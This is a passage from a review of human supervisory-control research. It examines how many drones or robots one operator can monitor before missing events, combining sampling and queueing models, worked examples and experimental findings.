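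A small online experiment comes closer to measuring whether people notice the loss of one robot. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying as a flock. Each drone was one of four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participant then reported its colour and rated the workload.

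Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, accuracy was lower than for an unchanged swarm of the same size, and when it shrank by eight or more, accuracy was higher. After small reductions, participants tended to report more workload than the new size alone would explain. In OFFSET, hazards could disable many robots within minutes, so the commander's group also changed size abruptly.

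Hunt and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of real drone failure, which software could often report. Their participants had no other task and knew that one drone would vanish in every clip. A commander who is busy with orders and expects no failure would probably notice fewer disappearances.

### Newer claims of one operator for many drones

Several armed forces and manufacturers have since announced systems of this kind. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, January 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off and send pictures to operators on the ground. The description doesn't include the number of operators.

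In 2026, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported flight trials of a system that is meant to let one operator control a group of drones. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling "multiple" aircraft. Both are companies' claims about their own products, and "multiple" is too vague to compare with a fan-out estimate. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced the development of software for one operator to control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms*, an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

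These claims are all about control, and none covers missed events. One person can send out ten drones with a single order, and the OFFSET commanders did so with far more, but a person who can do this may still not notice when a drone fails to arrive.

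## What the models predict about missed events as channels are added

The number of events a supervisor misses depends mainly on how long each event lasts, how long each look takes and how many other channels there are. The example below uses invented numbers to show how misses grow as channels are added.

A supervisor watches N vehicles that raise no alerts. Each vehicle has six events an hour, such as a drone drifting off its route, and each event is visible for 20 seconds. A look at one vehicle takes 2 seconds, and the supervisor notices any event in progress there. Noticing takes no extra time.

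### Regular and random looks

If the supervisor looks at the vehicles in a fixed order, the revisit interval is 2N seconds. With ten vehicles or fewer, at least one look falls within every event, so the supervisor misses nothing. With more than ten, the supervisor notices an event only if it begins in the last 20 seconds before the next look at that vehicle. The share of events missed is then

1 − 20/(2N)

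If the supervisor instead chooses each vehicle at random, they make ten looks while an event is visible, and each look has a 1/N chance of landing on the right vehicle. The chance that all ten go elsewhere is

(1 − 1/N)¹⁰

For vehicles that all need equal attention, the two rules amount to Senders's periodic and random constrained sampling models, which Eisma and colleagues simulated.

| Vehicles | Events per hour | Missed, regular looks | Missed, random looks | Noticed per hour, regular | Noticed per hour, random |
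|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0% | 11% | 30 | 27 |
| 10 | 60 | 0% | 35% | 60 | 39 |
| 20 | 120 | 50% | 60% | 60 | 48 |
| 40 | 240 | 75% | 78% | 60 | 54 |

Checking vehicles in a fixed order rather than at random greatly reduces missed events with ten vehicles, but hardly reduces them with forty. Someone who looks at random often returns to a vehicle they have just seen when there are few vehicles, but seldom does when there are many.

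Whether the supervisor looks at the vehicles in a regular round or at random, they cannot notice more than 60 events an hour on average. Each vehicle shows an event for 120 seconds of every hour, or one thirtieth of the time, so on average 60 of the supervisor's 1,800 looks an hour fall on an event in progress. Beyond ten vehicles, each extra vehicle in a regular round adds six events an hour, and the supervisor misses six more. With random looks, going from 20 vehicles to 40 adds 120 events an hour, but the supervisor notices only five or six more.

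A supervisor with 20 vehicles could also ignore ten and watch the other ten perfectly, and would still notice 60 events an hour. Once regular looks have reached the ceiling, redirecting them changes which events the supervisor misses, but not how many.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In Senders's conditional sampling model, the supervisor uses the last reading from each vehicle to decide how long it can wait. Suppose half of all looks show that a vehicle will have no event for the next 40 seconds, perhaps because a drone is on a long, clear leg of its route. The supervisor can leave such a vehicle for 60 seconds and any other for 20, so the average interval becomes 40 seconds. One person could then watch nearly 20 vehicles without missing an event. The limit is slightly below 20 because two vehicles will sometimes need a look at the same time. If events come without warning, the limit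 stays at ten vehicles.

*Unequal losses.* Carbonell's model and SEEV both allow some events to matter more than others. Suppose that ten of 20 vehicles carry passengers and ten carry parcels, and that the supervisor loses 10 points for each missed event on a passenger vehicle and 1 point for each on a parcel vehicle. If the supervisor looks regularly at all 20, they miss 30 events of each kind an hour and lose 330 points. If they watch only the passenger vehicles, they miss all 60 parcel events but lose only 60 points.

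Neither model implies a policy quite that extreme. In Carbonell's model, the risk from an unwatched channel keeps growing until the person looks at that channel. A supervisor who chose vehicles at random, with probability proportional to value, as in a simple version of SEEV, would miss 39 percent of passenger events and 91 percent of parcel events, and lose about 286 points an hour.

By Senders's load equation, longer looks lower the limit in proportion. If each look takes 3 seconds, a supervisor who looks at regular intervals starts to miss events at seven vehicles instead of eleven, and the ceiling falls from 60 events an hour to 40.

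Dealing with events also takes time, which the scheduling and queueing models include. If the supervisor spends 30 seconds fixing each event they notice, the ceiling again falls to 40, because repairs take up a third of every hour. The limit is also no longer sharp, because even with two vehicles, an event on one can begin and end while the supervisor is busy with the other.

Navigating robots can limit an operator more than looking for targets does. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, concluded that navigation was the limiting factor when one person searched an area with several robots. They recommended automating navigation and leaving the search for targets to people.

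If the supervisor looks at regular intervals but notices only half of the events they look at, they miss 25 percent of events with five vehicles, 50 percent with ten and 75 percent with twenty. The ceiling on events noticed falls to 30 an hour. N-SEEV leaves out this kind of failure, but it is familiar to people who watch security cameras. According to *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (2018), they may look at the video while thinking about something else, and miss long stretches of it.

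A longer look may be more reliable. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a model in which the operator can make wrong decisions and the expected reward from a task depends on how long the operator spends on it. Suppose that a 2-second look has a 50 percent chance of revealing an event and a 4-second look has a 90 percent chance. With five vehicles, the supervisor can give each event two short looks and notice 75 percent of events, or one long look and notice 90 percent. With twenty vehicles, short looks are slightly better, and the supervisor notices 25 percent of events with them and 22.5 percent with long looks. A supervisor trained on a few vehicles may therefore need to learn to look more briefly when given many.

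Suppose that an alert catches 80 percent of events and the supervisor responds to every alert immediately. If responding takes no time, the supervisor can miss only the 20 percent of events that trigger no alert. A supervisor who also checks the vehicles at regular intervals then misses 10 percent of all events with 20 vehicles and 15 percent with 40. One who looks only when alerted misses 20 percent. With 40 vehicles, regular checks therefore reduce misses by only five percentage points. With ten vehicles they reduce misses from 20 percent to none, so relying wholly on alerts does the most harm when there are few enough vehicles to watch properly.

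If noticing an event takes no time, the average miss rate is the same whether events come singly or together. Clustering matters when the supervisor has to stop and deal with each event, as in Nehme's simulation. Suppose each event takes 15 seconds to deal with, and a gust of wind pushes all five drones in a small fleet off course at once. The supervisor deals with the first, finds the second just in time, and misses the other three. Yet at six events per drone an hour, dealing with them all would take only an eighth of the supervisor's time. The average workload can therefore look safe even when the supervisor is likely to miss most of the events in an emergency.

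The supervisor could have looked at all five drones in ten seconds before dealing with any. This would have avoided missed events, in the sense of events nobody noticed, but some drones would then have had to wait for help, and the supervisor would have had to remember which.

### Comparing the models

The models make different predictions partly because they start from different information.

| Model | What it takes as input | Where it puts the limit | How performance fails | How well researchers have tested it |
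|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders's load equation | Bandwidth and look duration | Looks fill all of the person's time | The person can no longer read every channel on time | Several experiments confirm that looks rise with bandwidth, but less steeply than predicted |
| Senders's conditional sampling | Last reading, limits and bandwidth | Depends on how often readings come near their limits | Sudden changes on apparently safe channels go unseen | Students looked more at pointers near the line, but may have seen them in peripheral vision |
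| Carbonell's queue | Costs, limits and drift since the last look | No fixed number; total risk rises | Channels with low risk wait longest | Close fit to three pilots, after some adjustment |
| Sheridan's interval | Penalty for a look and loss from old readings | The best intervals no longer fit into the available time | Readings get older on every channel | People sampled more often than was best |
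| Tulga's scheduling | Value, duration and deadline of known tasks | Work fills all of the person's time | Less valuable tasks go undone | Small groups working with abstract blocks |
| SEEV and N-SEEV | Ratings of salience, effort, expectancy and value | No fixed number | Events in seldom-watched areas go unseen | Good fit to looking time; one small test on miss rates |
| Fan-out with waits | Neglect, interaction and waiting times | Vehicles' needs fill all of the operator's time | Vehicles wait for help | Cummings and Mitchell tested operators with four drones only |

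All the sampling models imply that once a person has no spare time, adding a channel makes them check at least some of the others less often. Models that include costs or expectations also imply that channels where events are rare and matter little lose attention first.

Police camera operators illustrate the second prediction. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, recorded the eye movements of two operators in Dundee, who had about 100 camera feeds on a wall of 47 screens. In all three shifts, both spent over 90 percent of the time looking at a single monitor in front of them, on which they called up one camera at a time. They watched nightclubs closely at night and seldom in the morning. They evidently used what they knew of the city to decide which cameras to ignore. The study did not measure how many incidents they missed.

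Senders's students looked at slow dials more than the theory required. But they had only six dials, and someone with a hundred would not have time for so many extra looks.

The models differ on whether there is a safe number of channels. The load equation and the assumption of regular looks imply a sharp limit, below which a careful observer misses nothing. With random looks, and in N-SEEV, the observer misses some events even with two channels, and the miss rate rises gradually as channels are added.

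It is hard to tell from group averages whether each person has a sharp limit, because sharp individual limits can produce a gradual decline in the average. In the example, suppose half the supervisors take 1.5 seconds per look and half take 3 seconds. With ten vehicles, the fast half miss nothing and the slow half miss a third of the events, for an average of 17 percent. An experimenter would have to test each person with many numbers of channels to see the sharp limits.

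Fan-out and a sampling model can give very different answers for the same vehicles. If each vehicle needs 30 seconds of help every ten minutes, the simple fan-out is 20. But if those 20 vehicles have no alerts and each need is visible for only 20 seconds, the sampling model predicts that the supervisor will notice about 40 of the 120 events an hour. Adding waiting times to the fan-out formula accounts for some of the difference, but an event that disappears unseen has no waiting time to record.

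In 1966, Senders and colleagues warned designers to apply cautiously their untested theoretical ideas, including the use of queueing theory to analyse overload.

### Experiments that added channels

In the experiment most like the example, Tickner and Poulton had observers watch video from a prison. Stainer and colleagues report that the observers missed 17 percent of suspicious events with four screens, 16 percent with nine and 36 percent with sixteen.

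This pattern is closer to regular looks than to random ones, since the share of events missed did not change when the number of screens rose from four to nine. The constant loss of about a sixth suggests that observers looked at some events without recognising them. If they fell behind as the formula predicts, they could keep up with about twelve screens before doing so. By the same calculation, they would detect only about 43 percent of events with 24 screens. Three data points are too few to test the formula, but an experiment with 24 screens would be a good test.

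In *Visual Monitoring of Multi-Channel Displays*, Gould and Schaffer (1966) asked untrained people to watch 8, 12, 16 or 24 channels of letters and numbers for particular combinations. When the display changed every ten seconds, people detected over 95 percent of the combinations with eight channels. They still detected at least 80 percent with up to 16 channels, even when the display changed every five seconds. Detection fell further with 24 channels and with faster changes.

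Both effects are in the direction the example predicts, since signals are visible for less time when the values change faster. But the signals depended on the values of all the channels at once, and reading 16 channels separately in five seconds would leave less than a third of a second for each. People probably took in several characters per look, so they can read a compact display in fewer looks than it has channels.

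Events that stay visible for longer are much harder to miss. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, had 48 students each watch 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Twenty times an hour, one aircraft's altitude changed to 999, and the student had up to a minute to respond. Only one of about 1,900 signals went undetected, but the average delay rose from 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft to 3.7 with 8 and 7.6 with 16.

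When students check the aircraft in a regular round, the average delay is half the revisit interval plus the time needed to respond, so it should rise steadily with the number of aircraft, as it roughly did. Every group had the same total number of signals, so the longer delays came from having more places to look rather than more events to handle. If the signals had lasted only five seconds, the students with 16 aircraft would probably have missed many of them.

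Only the students with 16 aircraft became slower over the two hours. Their longest delays grew while their shortest hardly changed, which Thackray and colleagues took as a sign of lapses in attention. They also describe an experiment by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein in which people watched up to 32 symbols. With 32 symbols and few signals, the average delay rose from 8 to 22 seconds during a 100-minute session. An event lasting 20 seconds would probably have been noticed at the start of that session, but could easily have been missed by the end. The models in the table have no term for this decline, so they may predict too few missed events for long shifts.

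### More drones and robots

Results with vehicles depend heavily on what the operator has to watch. In the drone study by Porat and colleagues, operators with marked status displays detected faults as quickly with ten aircraft as with five, probably because they could find a fault without reading every form. The researchers then added aircraft until operators reported losing control, which happened at the seventeenth.

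The limit was much lower for video feeds. In another part of the study, single operators watched a building through drone cameras and reported vehicles that entered or left. With the same decision aids, they missed 3 percent of the vehicles whether they had two drones or three, although different people took part in the two tests. With four drones, operators felt lost, and some watched three feeds or fewer. The example suggests that giving up a channel is no worse than looking at every channel too rarely. The change from three drones to four looks more like a sharp limit than a gradual decline.

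Adding robots can reduce the total found in search tasks. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, had people search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Performance improved from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, report the same pattern when people both steered the robots and searched for victims. If the only limit were how often the operator could look, the total would level off as robots were added. The fall suggests that each extra robot also took up time, for example in steering, that the operator could have spent searching.

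Storing pictures for the operator to look at later removes the time limit, so in theory it should prevent most misses. But *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* describes an earlier experiment in which operators marked victims on a map more accurately with live video than with stored panoramas. The panoramas did seem to make switching between robots less hurried. The accuracy result is only indirect evidence against the prediction, because marking a victim's location accurately is different from noticing the victim.

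*FleetScape* (2026) measured awareness of stopped drones directly. Six experienced pilots used a mixed-reality model of a city to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within a minute. The chance of a navigation failure rose in proportion to the size of the fleet, as in the example.

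| Fleet | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Inspection points per drone | Total inspection points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 drones | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 drones | 0.61 | 32.1 | 482 |

The last column is the second figure multiplied by the number of drones. Awareness fell sharply between five drones and ten, but output per drone fell only slightly. A company that measured only output would have missed the loss of awareness. The lower output per drone with 15 drones is harder to interpret, because the city had only 532 inspection points and the drones may have been running out of them.

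The awareness scores do not measure miss rates, and with six pilots the small difference in scores between 10 and 15 drones means little. With the largest fleet, the pilots also relied more on the automation and more often dealt with problems as they arose. One pilot described going through a mental checklist of the drones' spacing, progress on the buildings, warning sounds and batteries. This resembles a regular round, but each channel is a kind of problem rather than a single drone, so the list need not get longer as the fleet grows.

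### When larger fleets do not bring more events

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested a much larger increase. Six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing each supervised about 30 simulated drones in the air for an hour, and later the same day about 76. Neither workload nor awareness got significantly worse. The pilots answered 93 percent of questions about the situation correctly with the smaller fleet and 96 percent with the larger one. The researchers write that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

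The result is compatible with the sampling models, because more than doubling the number of drones did not add events and hardly changed the number of channels. Every session had the same three kinds of surprise: one crewed aircraft nearby, two crewed aircraft nearby, and bad weather. The drones made their deliveries automatically, and in practice the pilot's only decision was whether to pause the whole system. Pilots spent most of their time looking at a map of other air traffic, which covered the same area however many drones were flying.

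The researchers also modelled the pilots' workload on a computer, using the average numbers of drones from the experiment. They assumed that workload rises with the logarithm of the number of drones, because people can search a display without checking every item. Under this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 increases workload by about 17 percent. The model predicted overload with either fleet, but the measured workload stayed in the normal range. The formula may suit a display where problems stand out, but a supervisor who has to open each vehicle's page will need time in proportion to the number of vehicles.

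The order of the sessions could also have hidden some harm, since every pilot had the larger fleet second. This may have mattered a lot for the weather event, a change in a short text report at the corner of a screen. With the smaller fleet, four of the six pilots had apparently still not reacted more than two minutes after the change. With the larger fleet, no more than one was that late. Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the pilots had learned in the first session. The benefit of knowing that the report might change evidently outweighed any harm from the 46 extra drones.
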